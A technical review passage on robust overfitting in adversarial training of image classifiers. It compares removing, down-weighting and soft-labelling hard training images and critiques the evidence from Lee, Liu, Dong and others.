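Removing the hardest fifth of the images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. The loss of clean accuracy would follow from Feldman's argument if many of these images are rare but correctly labeled. When Lee and colleagues varied the share of hard images removed between 0 and 35%, robust accuracy improved up to about 20% and then began to fall.

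These figures measure the peak and are little evidence about the late decline. Lee and colleagues state that they used the best checkpoint when they varied the share, and the 51.80% very likely comes from a best checkpoint too. The runs also lasted only 110 epochs, leaving ten after the first cut for any decline to develop.

Removing the hardest 10% of examples gave smaller gains on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues tested this removal on four datasets, with both PGD training and TRADES, and accuracy under A³ rose in all eight cases. The gains ranged from 0.03 points on STL-10, a small dataset of larger photographs, to 5.7 points on SVHN, both with PGD training. Most were below one point, and Lee and colleagues do not report how much results varied across repeated runs, so the smallest gains may be noise.

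The benefit also depends on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, removing the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under the A³ attack by 0.7 points with PGD training and lowered it by 0.2 points with TRADES. At 2/255, the same removal lowered accuracy with both methods.

A theorem by Lee and colleagues helps explain this. For a logistic classifier with two classes, the size of an image's gradient is roughly $1/(1+e^{d})$, where $d$ is the image's distance from the boundary on the correct side. An attack of size $\epsilon$ reduces that distance to $d-\epsilon$. Without an attack, a hard image at $d$ = 1 has a gradient of 0.27 and an easy one at $d$ = 4 has a gradient of 0.02. With $\epsilon$ = 1, the gradients are 0.50 and 0.05, so the difference between them grows from 0.25 to 0.45. The theorem guarantees such growth only while $\epsilon$ is less than the average of the two distances. Within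 that range, a stronger attack gives hard images more influence over the weights, so removing them should matter more. The theorem doesn't show whether that influence is harmful.

### Why the choice of attack changes the answer

Lee and colleagues also tested the same networks with an ordinary PGD attack, and the gain often disappeared. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, removing the hardest 10% of examples lowered accuracy under PGD from 56.44% to 56.18%, while accuracy under A³ rose from 51.80% to 52.56%. Accuracy under PGD rose in four of the eight cases and fell in the other four.

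This may account for part of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues, whose training curves appear to use PGD. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results don't show a higher peak under that attack either. The two groups also used different networks, and Liu and colleagues left out the hard images from the start.

This pattern is the opposite of false robustness, since the gain appears under the stronger attack. In seven of the eight cases, removing hard images narrowed the gap between accuracy under PGD and under A³. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* similarly reports that removing low-quality images makes weak attacks less likely to overestimate robustness. A plausible reason is that a network can learn to resist the perturbations PGD finds for a hard image without resisting the better ones A³ finds.

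The test images can also distort the estimate. Earlier work reviewed in the same study identified images that are unusually resistant to perturbation, and including them in a validation set makes the measured robustness much less reliable. Researchers who remove images from training should therefore keep the test set unchanged, as Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did.

### Accuracy at the end of training

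Lee and colleagues trained networks from the start without the 5,000 hardest images and reported their accuracy at the last checkpoint, which we need to see how removal affects the late decline.

| Final test accuracy (%) | Clean images | PGD attack | A³ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, all images | 86.82 | 50.25 | 46.07 |
| PGD training, without the 5,000 hardest | 85.99 | 52.36 | 48.81 |
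| TRADES, all images | 84.83 | 51.43 | 46.69 |
| TRADES, without the 5,000 hardest | 84.71 | 53.44 | 48.78 |

Removing the examples raised final accuracy under the A³ attack by 2.7 points with PGD training and 2.1 points with TRADES, but slightly lowered clean accuracy. Final accuracy under the PGD attack also rose.

With PGD training, final accuracy under A³ was about 3 points higher without the hardest images than with them, whether they had their original labels or random ones. So training on these images appears to lower accuracy by about that much whichever labels they have. The experiment with random labels left open whether fitting the images is harmless or equally harmful with any label. This comparison helps settle that question, and it is the best evidence in Lee and colleagues' paper that fitting hard images does harm.

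The hardest 5,000 images (10%) don't account for the whole decline, though. Lee and colleagues don't give a best checkpoint for these runs, but their shorter runs allow a rough comparison. In those, the peak was 51.80% with all images and 52.56% without the hardest 5,000. The decline from these peaks to the final figures of the longer runs is about 5.7 points with all images and 3.8 without the hardest 5,000, so removing them would prevent about a third of it. This is only an estimate, because the runs differ in length and in when the images were removed, but it is consistent with the other 45,000 images contributing too.

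In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed images at the point in training when robust test accuracy normally starts to fall. They trained one network on 10,000 hard and 10,000 random images until the learning rate cut, then continued training it separately on all 20,000 images, only the hard ones, and only the random ones. Robust test accuracy rose when they kept only the random images and fell in the other two cases.

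All three continuations started from the same network, so differences in early training can't explain the result. The result also contrasts with Yu and colleagues' finding that ignoring large-loss images from about epoch 100 still left a clear decline. Yu and colleagues selected images by their current loss, whereas Lee and colleagues selected them by how often the network had misclassified them earlier. Selecting by current loss misses hard images whose loss has just fallen, but selecting by past misclassifications still catches them. If such images cause much of the overfitting, that would explain why the two results differ.

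The mixture exaggerates the effect because half of it came from the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10. The experiment also lacks a fourth continuation, with 5,000 hard and 5,000 random images, which would show whether halving the dataset by itself changes the course of training.

### The missing control

Removing examples by difficulty also changes the size of the training set. A smaller set normally makes a network less robust. It also means fewer weight updates in each epoch, which could reduce overfitting because the network trains less. With batches of 128 images, an epoch has 391 updates on 50,000 images and 313 on 40,000. The obvious control is to remove the same number of images at random.

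On CIFAR-10, *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) found that removing a random 40% of the images lowered accuracy under the strongest attack by about 8 points, although pruning improved accuracy in some settings. If removing a random 20% (10,000 images) also lowers accuracy, then comparing Lee and colleagues' pruned network with one trained on all the data understates the benefit of choosing hard images to remove. We can't say by how much, because Lee and colleagues didn't test removing 10,000 images at random.

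Removing the 10,000 easiest images raises the hardest 10,000 from 20% of the training set to 25%. The hard-example view already predicts some loss of robustness from that change, so this experiment can't stand in for removing images at random. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* does include random removal, which reduced the late decline in robustness much less than removing low-quality images did. Dataset size is therefore unlikely to explain the benefit of removing low-quality images.

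A bigger problem is that most of Lee and colleagues' hard images are animals, so removing them changes how often each class appears in training. To test whether this matters, they removed the hardest 10% of each class instead of the hardest 10% overall, using TRADES and four measures of difficulty.

| Measure of difficulty | Hardest 10% overall | Hardest 10% of each class |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors during training | 54.64 | 54.22 |
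| Cross-entropy loss | 54.45 | 54.01 |
| Distance from the one-hot label | 54.28 | 54.07 |
| Accuracy when held out (C-score) | 54.25 | 53.97 |

*Robust test accuracy under A³ (%). With all images, it is 54.08%.*

When the classes stayed balanced, the change from the baseline ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, so there was practically no gain. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that balancing makes the selection of harmful images less effective. They could well be right, because the balanced rule removes 500 trucks whether or not they are especially hard, and keeps many harder cats.

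But the gain might instead come from having fewer animals in the training set, regardless of which ones are removed. Lee and colleagues' PGD-trained network resisted A³ on 67.62% of test images from the five easier classes and on only 35.98% from the five harder ones. A network trained on fewer cats might predict "cat" less often, which could make it harder for an attack to make it mistake a dog or a horse for a cat. It would lose some accuracy on cats and gain some on other classes. Lee and colleagues don't report accuracy by class for the pruned networks, so their results don't rule this out.

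The class-balanced result suggests another reason Liu and colleagues found no benefit at the peak. They kept their 10,000-image subsets balanced and may have done the same for the larger ones.

A better control would remove random images in the same class proportions as the hard set. If the hard set contained 2,000 cats and 100 ships, the control would drop 2,000 random cats and 100 random ships. Both networks should train for the same number of updates and be evaluated with AutoAttack at their best and last checkpoints. If the network trained without the hard images were more robust, the difference would have to come from which images were removed.

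### Filtering with two networks

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues used Co-teaching, which other researchers designed for datasets with wrong labels. It trains two networks side by side. In each batch, each network picks the images with the smallest loss, and the other network updates its weights on only those images. The idea is that an image with a wrong label usually has a high loss early in training, so neither network gets much chance to memorize it.

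| AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Best | Last | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |
| PGD training with Co-teaching | 49.60 | 48.49 | 1.11 |

Co-teaching improves both measures, and its last checkpoint is more robust than the baseline's best. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that small-loss images cause the decline, because Co-teaching trains on exactly those images. If a small loss were harmful in itself, Co-teaching should make the decline worse.

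The outcome makes more sense if the harm comes from hard images that the network fits late. Co-teaching skips an image while its loss is high, so the network gets fewer updates that would lower that loss. Yu and colleagues' filter for large-loss images didn't stop the decline, but the filter was applied late and used a fixed threshold. Co-teaching compares images within a batch, so it keeps leaving out the relatively hard ones even after every loss has fallen.

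Using two networks could limit the effect of mistakes that only one of them makes, but this probably matters less here than with random labeling errors. Independently trained networks have high loss on mostly the same images, so both would tend to exclude the same ones. Comparing the method with a version that drops random images from each batch would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing images by loss.

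### Giving hard images less weight

Hard images can also be kept in training with less influence. Lee and colleagues gave an image less weight in the loss the more often the network had misclassified it. Accuracy under A³ rose from 51.80% to 53.20% with PGD training and from 54.08% to 54.88% with TRADES. The gain with PGD training was close to what they got by removing the hardest fifth of the images, but clean accuracy fell by only 1.1 points instead of 2.5. Apparently, hard images can still help clean accuracy when they have less weight.

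Liu and colleagues weighted each perturbed image by the probability $p$ that the network currently gives its labeled class. If the weight is treated as a constant, the gradient of the loss with respect to the labeled class's score has size $p(1-p)$ instead of $1-p$. For a hard image at $p$ = 0.2, it falls from 0.80 to 0.16, and for an easy one at $p$ = 0.9, from 0.10 to 0.09. The hard image's influence therefore drops from eight times the easy one's to less than twice. An image at $p$ = 0.5 now has more influence than either, with a gradient of 0.25.

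One test of weighting examples used a fast form of adversarial training that stores each image's perturbation and improves it by one step per epoch. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.15% with weights, compared with 44.48% for the published version without them, and the training curves no longer showed the late decline. Another test applied weighting while fine-tuning robust networks on additional images. After five epochs, weighting raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.49% to 56.41% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.18% to 72.72% on SVHN. After a single epoch, the gain on SVHN was only 0.02 points.

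The same weights failed badly when Lee and colleagues ran Liu and colleagues' code in standard adversarial training, with 25.91% clean accuracy and 21.93% accuracy under A³. The weights may reinforce themselves. A network that happened to do better on ships early in training would give ships more weight, improve on them further, and learn less about cats. An accuracy of 26% is about what we'd expect from a network that had learned two or three of the ten classes. The successful runs were better protected against this because fine-tuning started from a trained network and the fast method used equal weights for the first five epochs. Lee and colleagues' own weights are much more stable because they come from 90 epochs of errors.

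### Existing methods that avoid hard images

Liu and colleagues also examined how two existing methods that reduce robust overfitting treat hard images. Instance-adaptive training gives each image its own perturbation budget. The budget grows by 1.9/255 if the network withstands an attack slightly larger than the current budget, and shrinks by the same amount if the network fails at the current budget. By the end, budgets had a correlation of 0.844 with the difficulty score $d(x)$, which is high for easy images, so hard images tended to get small budgets.

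Self-adaptive training weights each image by the largest probability in a running average of the network's predictions. The easiest tenth of the images had weights close to 1, and the hardest tenth around 0.4. The method also replaces the one-hot label with the running average, so its results can't be attributed to the weights alone.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the successful methods all avoid fitting hard perturbed images. This seems right as a description, but it does little to establish cause. A rule that shrinks the perturbation budget whenever the network fails will give hard images small budgets by design. Networks also fit hard images last, so almost any method that prevents a close fit to the training set will leave mainly hard images unfitted. A small change in the learning rate schedule would do this without any reference to difficulty. Instance-adaptive training also lowers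 the average budget, and smaller budgets reduce robust overfitting anyway, so its benefit may not come from how it treats hard images.

### Giving vulnerable images more weight

Other researchers have done the opposite and told the network to concentrate on the images it finds hardest to defend. Their reasoning is that an image the network already classifies securely needs no more attention. Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), which Wang, Zou and colleagues proposed in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020), minimizes

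$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the perturbed image plus a penalty that grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class. The second is the TRADES penalty for differences between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images, multiplied by $1 - p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the labeled class on the clean image. An image with $p_y(x)$ = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with 0.9 gets 0.1.

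MART challenges the hard-example view less directly than it appears to, because its weighted term doesn't contain the label. If the network classifies a clean photograph of a cat as a dog, the term pushes it to classify the perturbed photograph as a dog too. That target is easier to fit than "cat" and doesn't require the network to memorize anything. MART therefore emphasizes hard images mainly by penalizing inconsistent predictions on them, while the first term weights all images equally.

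Lee and colleagues trained MART alongside the standard methods on CIFAR-10.

| Robust test accuracy (%) | PGD attack | A³ attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 56.44 | 51.80 |
| TRADES | 58.46 | 54.08 |
| MART | 59.05 | 52.19 |

MART is the best of the three under the PGD attack, but most of its apparent advantage disappears under A³, which is stronger. There it beats PGD training by only 0.4 points and does worse than TRADES.

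Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2021, puts the weight on the whole loss. It counts the number of PGD steps $\kappa$ needed to make the network misclassify an image, up to a maximum of $K$, and sets

$$w=\tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\Big(\lambda+5\Big(1-\frac{2\kappa}{K}\Big)\Big)\Big]$$

before rescaling the weights within each batch. With $\lambda$ = 0 and $K$ = 10, an image that the network gets wrong without any attack has a weight of almost 1. An image that takes five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that survives all ten has a weight of 0.00005. Unlike MART, GAIRAT does push the network toward the labels of the most vulnerable images, and it practically ignores the secure ones.

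Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found that much of GAIRAT's robustness was false. When they multiplied the network's class scores by a constant before computing the attack, its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 55% to 44%. GAIRAT gives secure images almost no weight, so training does little to raise the network's confidence on them, and its predictions stay flat enough to make PGD less effective. Yu and colleagues later found the same weakness in the loss-scaling version of MLCAT.

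GAIRAT's failure is weaker evidence than Liu and colleagues suggest for their claim that networks shouldn't fit hard images, because loss scaling has the same weakness even though it gives extra weight to small-loss images. Large changes in the images' weights, in either direction, can disturb the network's confidence enough to weaken PGD attacks. Testing the hard-example view with GAIRAT would require comparing its best and last checkpoints under AutoAttack with those of a network trained with the same spread of weights assigned to images at random.

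## What happens when labels are softened or replaced

Giving a hard image less weight slows the network in fitting it, but the loss still reaches zero only when the network is completely confident in the labeled class. Changing the target changes where training leads. If $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives class $j$ and $t_j$ is the target for that class, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the score of class $j$ is

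$$p_j-t_j$$

Training stops changing a prediction once it matches the target. If the network gives a perturbed cat a 50% probability of "cat", the gradient on the "cat" logit has size 0.5 with a one-hot label and 0.1 with a target of 0.6. The soft target therefore reduces the image's influence on training and limits how confident the network becomes about it.

If robust overfitting comes from labels that don't fit the perturbed images, better labels should prevent it. Several methods that change the labels prevent most of it, but it's less clear whether they do so because the new labels are better.

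### Five rules for choosing the target

Uniform label smoothing gives every image's labeled class a fixed probability $s$ and divides the rest equally among the other classes. With $s$ = 0.9 on CIFAR-10, the target for a cat image is 90% "cat" and 1.1% for each of the other nine classes, whether the image is clear or blurred.

Self-adaptive training replaces the label with a running average of the network's own predictions:

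$$t\leftarrow\alpha\,t+(1-\alpha)\,p$$

If the average starts from the one-hot label and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the label's direct share of the target falls to 35% after ten updates and below 1% after 44. An image that the network never became confident about then has a low-confidence target.

Temporal ensembling, the method of Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, also keeps a running average $\hat p$ but leaves the one-hot label in place. It adds a penalty for moving away from the average:

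$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'),y)+w\,\|f_\theta(x')-\hat p\|^2$$

They compute a moving average of the network's predictions on the clean image, with $\alpha$ = 0.9, and gradually raise the penalty weight $w$ to 30. Suppose the label is "cat" and the average is 50% "cat" and 50% "dog". At $w$ = 30, the loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.52, so the one-hot label moves the prediction by only 2 percentage points. The average then rises toward the prediction, which lets the prediction rise further. If clean and perturbed predictions stay equal, the probability of "cat" reaches about 0.64 after another hundred epochs, so the penalty slows memorization but doesn't stop it.

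Chengyu Dong and colleagues take their targets from a second network, which they adversarially train beforehand. The target for a perturbed image is

$$t=\lambda\,f(x';T)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{1}_y$$

where $\mathbf{1}_y$ is the one-hot label and $\lambda$ is the weight on the earlier network's prediction. The temperature $T$ divides the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, so a value above 1 flattens the prediction. With $\lambda$ = 0.8, a probability of 0.5 for the labeled class becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. For CIFAR-10 they use $\lambda$ = 0.8 and $T$ = 1.47. If the earlier network divides its probability 90% to 10% between two classes, the temperature lowers the 90% to 82%, and mixing in the label raises it again to 85%.

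Difficulty-proportional label smoothing, from Lee and colleagues, gives the labeled class the probability

$$t_y=1-(1-s)\,h$$

and divides the rest equally. Here $h$ is the number of times the network misclassified the clean image during the first 90 epochs, rescaled to run from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest. On CIFAR-10, $s$ is 0.5. An image with no errors keeps its one-hot label, and the hardest image gets 50% for its labeled class and 5.6% for each of the others.

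The next table compares these targets for one perturbed image of a cat. The current network, its running average and the earlier network all give it 50% "cat" and 50% "dog".

| Rule | Probability of "cat" that training aims for |
|---|---|
| One-hot label | 1.00 |
| Uniform smoothing, $s$ = 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Difficulty-proportional smoothing, half as many errors as the hardest image | 0.75 |
| Calibrated prediction, $\lambda$ = 0.8 | 0.60 |
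| Temporal ensembling, $w$ = 30 | 0.52 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.50 |

### Accuracy at the best and last checkpoints

The first four rows below show results from Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, and the last three show results from Chengyu Dong and colleagues. Both groups tested 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. The "fixed mixture" uses $T$ = 2 and $\lambda$ = 0.5, values from earlier work on distillation (training one network on another's predictions).

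| AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Best | Last | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |
| Uniform smoothing | 49.02 | 44.39 | 4.63 |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21 | 49.73 | 0.48 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 |
| One-hot labels (second group) | 47.35 | 41.42 | 5.93 |
| Fixed mixture | 48.76 | 46.33 | 2.43 |
| Calibrated prediction | 49.05 | 48.80 | 0.25 |

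The two baselines agree closely, so we can compare the declines across groups, though differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Self-adaptive training, temporal ensembling and calibrated predictions each remove more than four fifths of the decline. Their last checkpoints are also more robust than the best checkpoint with one-hot labels, so they improve robustness more than early stopping does.

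Uniform smoothing removes only about a fifth of the decline. If a network gives a hard image's label a probability of 0.3, smoothing the target from 1 to 0.9 only reduces the gradient from 0.7 to 0.6, and the network can memorize the new target much as it did the old one. The other three methods adjust each image's target to what a network predicts for that image.

The fixed mixture falls in between. Half of its target is the one-hot label, so the labeled class always gets at least 50%, compared with at least 20% under the calibrated target. The comparison suggests that the decline shrinks as the one-hot label gets less weight, although the temperatures also differ.

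Calibrated targets also kept the decline below half a point on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with three other architectures, and with TRADES and single-step training in place of PGD. Chengyu Dong and colleagues also tested the networks with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, so flat probabilities don't weaken it. Final accuracy was 57.54% with calibrated targets and 51.63% with one-hot labels, which suggests that the gain isn't false robustness.

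The methods differ more in clean accuracy. At the last checkpoint, calibrated targets lower it by 0.4 points compared with one-hot labels, temporal ensembling by 2.0 and self-adaptive training by 3.0.

Hameed and Buesser attributed the failure of temporal ensembling on SVHN to the penalty starting too late, and the SVHN runs of Yinpeng Dong and colleagues support this explanation. Those runs lasted only 80 epochs, so the penalty must have started earlier, and the decline in robust accuracy shrank from 8.4 points to 0.8. However, the two groups' learning rate schedules may also have differed.

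Lee and colleagues compared several of these methods on the larger WRN-28-10. Under the A³ attack, accuracy was 51.80% with one-hot labels, 52.84% with temporal ensembling, 52.94% with self-adaptive training and 53.98% with their own method. These are almost certainly peak values. Averaging the network's weights during training, which changes no labels, raised the accuracy of their own method to 55.91%. This added 1.9 points, nearly as much as the 2.2 points their method gained over one-hot labels by softening them.

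### Softening hard images and easy images

Lee and colleagues varied which images got soft labels. When they applied smoothing with $s$ = 0.9 to only the hardest images, robust accuracy rose by about as much as when they removed those images, and clean accuracy fell less. When they smoothed only the easiest images, robust accuracy fell.

They also compared uniform smoothing with smoothing proportional to each example's difficulty, using roughly the same average amount. On CIFAR-10, the average target for the labeled class was 0.90 under both rules, so the rules differed mainly in how they distributed smoothing across examples.

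| Accuracy under A³ (%) | One-hot | Uniform | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 51.80 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.08 | 54.02 | 55.19 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 27.36 | 27.67 | 29.33 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.05 | 27.83 | 29.68 |
| SVHN, PGD training | 35.20 | 38.44 | 42.01 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 47.46 | 46.37 | 49.05 |
| STL-10, PGD training | 33.12 | 32.05 | 34.75 |
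| STL-10, TRADES | 33.16 | 33.99 | 36.06 |

Uniform smoothing raised accuracy in four of eight cases and lowered it in the other four, while proportional smoothing raised it in all eight, by 1.1 to 6.8 points. This suggests that soft labels do more than make the network less confident in general, since that effect shouldn't depend so much on which images get them. We would expect this pattern if the labels of hard images no longer fit once an attack perturbs the images, while the labels of easy images remain correct.

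We would also expect softer labels to help if the labels are right but fitting hard images does harm. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, removing hard images or reducing their weight raised accuracy under A³ by about 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 for softening their labels. Neither removing images nor reducing their weight improves the labels. Softer labels may add something, but most of the gain appears without them.

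Results at smaller perturbation budgets are harder to explain by wrong labels. At 2/255, proportional smoothing still raised accuracy under A³ by 1.5 points with PGD training and 0.5 with TRADES, although an attack that small should hardly ever change what an image shows and robust overfitting is weak at that budget. The method also helped at 8/255 when Lee and colleagues measured difficulty using networks trained without any attack, though only about half as much. An image can be hard for such a network because its clean label is ambiguous, so unsuitable labels may still play a part. But the result suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on identifying labels that the attack has spoiled.

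In an extreme case among the SVHN runs, $s$ is 0.1, so the hardest image gets a target of 10% for each of the ten digits, which contains no information about its label. With PGD training, accuracy under PGD rose from 52.88% to 76.53%, but accuracy under A³ rose only from 35.20% to 42.01%. Most of the apparent gain was false robustness, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The remaining gain of 6.8 points is still the table's largest under A³.

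They also offer a theorem to justify smoothing in proportion to difficulty. It extends their model of memorized features, in which each image has a robust feature of strength $\alpha_i$ and a memorization feature of strength $\gamma_i$, and the classifier should give all its weight to the robust feature. Smoothing multiplies the image's contribution to both weights by $2s_i-1$. By the theorem, the best $s_i$ is proportional to $\alpha_i$.

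The proof doesn't establish this. Up to an error in sign, the quantity to minimize is

$$-\sum_i(2s_i-1)(\alpha_i-\gamma_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad 0.5\le s_i\le1$$

This expression is linear in each $s_i$, so the minimum lies at one end of the allowed range. The best value is 1 for an image whose robust feature is stronger than its memorization feature, and 0.5 for an image whose memorization feature is stronger. With two classes, a target of 0.5 contains no information, so using it amounts to removing the image. In this model, the best strategy is therefore to prune images at a threshold. The support for graded smoothing comes from the experiments, where the right threshold is unknown and a gradual rule may be safer.

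### What the calibrated settings measure

The choice of $T$ and $\lambda$ seems to give the label-noise explanation stronger support. Chengyu Dong and colleagues choose both before training the final network, by finding the values whose targets best predict the labels of perturbed validation images. They then compare these values with the results of two searches, one varying $T$ with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.8 and the other varying $\lambda$ with $T$ fixed at 2. In both searches, the setting with the best validation score also gives the best robust accuracy and practically no decline. If this method finds the targets closest to the true label probabilities, the most accurate labels also prevent overfitting best.

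Their score is the average of $-\ln t_y$ over the validation images, where $t_y$ is the target probability of the image's label. Over many images, this average is lowest when the targets equal the true probabilities of the labels. For example, if 60% of a group of similar-looking images are cats, the best target for each is 60% "cat".

Nobody has labeled the perturbed validation images, so the procedure has to use the labels of the original photographs. According to the theory of Chengyu Dong and colleagues, the perturbation makes these labels wrong. This error can't be detected from the score, because the score is calculated with the original labels as the right answers.

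The calibrated target therefore measures how well the earlier network can recover the original label from a perturbed image. Suppose people still recognize the right animal in every perturbed photograph, but the network confuses many cats with dogs. Among images it gives a 60% probability of "cat", about 60% might really be cats. Calibration would then produce a target near 60% because of the network's limits, even though every one-hot label was correct.

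The value of $\lambda$ is also difficult to interpret. A mixture that contained the true label of each validation image would get a perfect score at $\lambda$ = 0, because it would repeat the answer. To avoid this, Chengyu Dong and colleagues replace the one-hot label with the prediction of an overfitted network, usually the last checkpoint of an ordinary run. So $\lambda$ = 0.8 means that the blend that best predicts the validation labels is 80% one network's prediction and 20% an overfitted network's. The overfitted network is a reasonable substitute because it nearly reproduces the one-hot labels on training images, but it is often wrong on validation images, so the blend doesn't directly measure how far one-hot labels are from the truth.

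The match between the calibrated and the best settings is still impressive, but it doesn't require wrong labels. Calibration selects targets that predict the labels of new images under attack. Robust test accuracy measures almost the same ability, so it isn't surprising that networks trained on those targets score highest.

The accompanying theorems add little because they are trivially true. They guarantee that some temperature, or some mixing weight, makes the target at least as close to the true probabilities as the raw prediction is, but a temperature of 1 or a weight of 1 does this by leaving the prediction unchanged. The proof of the first theorem contains a more useful result, that a target giving the most likely class its true probability is never further from the true probabilities than the one-hot label, however it divides the remaining probability. This result requires a temperature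 chosen for each image. Chengyu Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their single temperature and mixing weight improve labels over the whole training set but can't do so image by image.

They built an artificial dataset with known true class probabilities to check whether one temperature and one $\lambda$ can suit most images. They blended each CIFAR-10 image with one from another class and kept only the first image's label. The best temperatures for individual images fell mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the best values of $\lambda$ mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. These ranges are fairly narrow, but they may not hold for attacked images, because blending two photographs is a much simpler change than an attack.

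### Soft targets that describe the image badly

Some successful targets are probably less accurate than the labels they replace. For example, a hard image might truly be 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" after an attack. The one-hot label "cat" is at a total variation distance of 0.40 from these probabilities. Difficulty-proportional smoothing could give the image a target of 50% "cat" and 5.6% for each of the other nine classes, including "ship" and "truck". That target is at a distance of 0.44, so it contains more label noise than the one-hot label by Chengyu Dong and colleagues' own measure. Spreading probability evenly over the other classes would be accurate only if the image could equally well show any of them.

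Calibrated targets can go wrong in a different way, by favoring the wrong class. If the earlier network gives a perturbed cat 30% "cat" and 70% "dog", then with $\lambda$ = 0.8 and no temperature scaling, the target is 44% "cat" and 56% "dog". The final network then learns to classify that cat as a dog. With only two plausible classes, this happens whenever the earlier network gives the right class less than 37.5%. People still recognize most images perturbed by 8/255, so many of these targets must favor a class that hardly anyone would choose, yet training on them improves robustness.

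*NoiLin*, which injects wrong labels to improve adversarial training, is the most direct challenge to the idea that labels must become more accurate. If the method redraws the flips each time it uses an image, their average effect is easy to calculate. Suppose it changes the label with probability $\eta$, choosing equally among the other $C-1$ classes. The expected loss is

$$-(1-\eta)\ln p_y-\frac{\eta}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne y}\ln p_j$$

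This is exactly the loss for uniform smoothing with $s=1-\eta$, so flipping 10% of labels at random acts on average like a soft target of 0.9. The equivalence assumes a fixed perturbed image, but that image may change if the attack also uses the flipped label.

The network can memorize flipped labels if they stay the same throughout training. Lee and colleagues gave the hardest images fixed random labels and saw no gain in robustness. Changing the labels seems to help when it keeps the network from settling on a confident answer for an image, even if the new labels are wrong.

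The details of the target matter, since uniform smoothing works much less well than targets that vary from image to image. A defender of the label-noise explanation could cite this result, but the targets can vary both in how soft they are and in which wrong classes share the remaining probability. Only the second depends on what the perturbed image has come to resemble.

Calibrated targets might help by limiting the network's confidence or by giving it accurate information about the wrong classes. One could separate these explanations by shuffling the wrong-class probabilities among images with the same label and nearly the same probability for it. A cat image that resembles a dog might then get a target with "frog" in second place. Each target would be as soft as before but would describe its image less accurately. If the decline in robust test accuracy stayed small, limiting confidence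 would be enough to explain the benefit. If the decline grew again, the network must have been learning something true from the wrong-class probabilities. Difficulty-proportional smoothing, which spreads those probabilities evenly, already suggests that much of the gain would survive.

### Correct labels that a network can only memorize

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* gives a reason why a soft target might work better than a correct one-hot label. The study trained networks of four architectures on CIFAR-10 in six ways: PGD training, TRADES, and training on the predictions of four different robust "teacher" networks. It used ten random seeds for each combination of architecture and method, and kept each network's most robust checkpoint. For each architecture, it then counted the training images that all sixty networks misclassified, and called these images robustly unlearnable.

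| Architecture | Unlearnable images |
|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 |

The number falls steeply as networks get larger. The researchers conclude that smaller networks can't represent the features needed to classify these images robustly, and that the images aren't corrupted. On this view, the label "cat" is right, and a larger network could learn it from features that are actually in the image.

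Their theory shows what a small network might do with such a label. Each input consists of several patches, one with a class signal and the rest with random noise. Most inputs have a signal that the network can learn, but a few have one that it can't represent at all. For one of these few, the network starts at a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes. If the target for the correct class is $q$, the gradient has size

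$$|0.5-q|$$

A confident teacher, or a one-hot label, has $q$ near 1 and produces a gradient of about 0.5. The network can't use the signal in that input, so it can reduce the loss only by memorizing the input's noise. Over time, the memorized noise outweighs the signal learned from other inputs, and the network becomes less robust. An uncertain teacher has $q$ = 0.5 and produces no gradient, so the network isn't pushed to memorize the noise.

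The confident teacher in this model is both correct and robust, because it relies on a real feature that the smaller network can't use. The uncertain teacher's predictions contain less information about the image, but they are still the better target for the smaller network. If real networks behave this way, the success of relabeling shows that a network couldn't learn some labels robustly, not that those labels were wrong.

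The theory's assumptions differ from real training conditions. Attacks during training can change only the patch with the signal, so the network isn't discouraged from relying on noise as it would be in real adversarial training. The researchers adopt this restriction to show that the failure occurs even in an idealized setting. Lee and colleagues' model of memorized features needs a similar restriction before hard images do realistic damage. The theory also assumes very few unlearnable images, with their number at most proportional to the logarithm of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that logarithm is about 8, whereas the experiments found thousands of such images.

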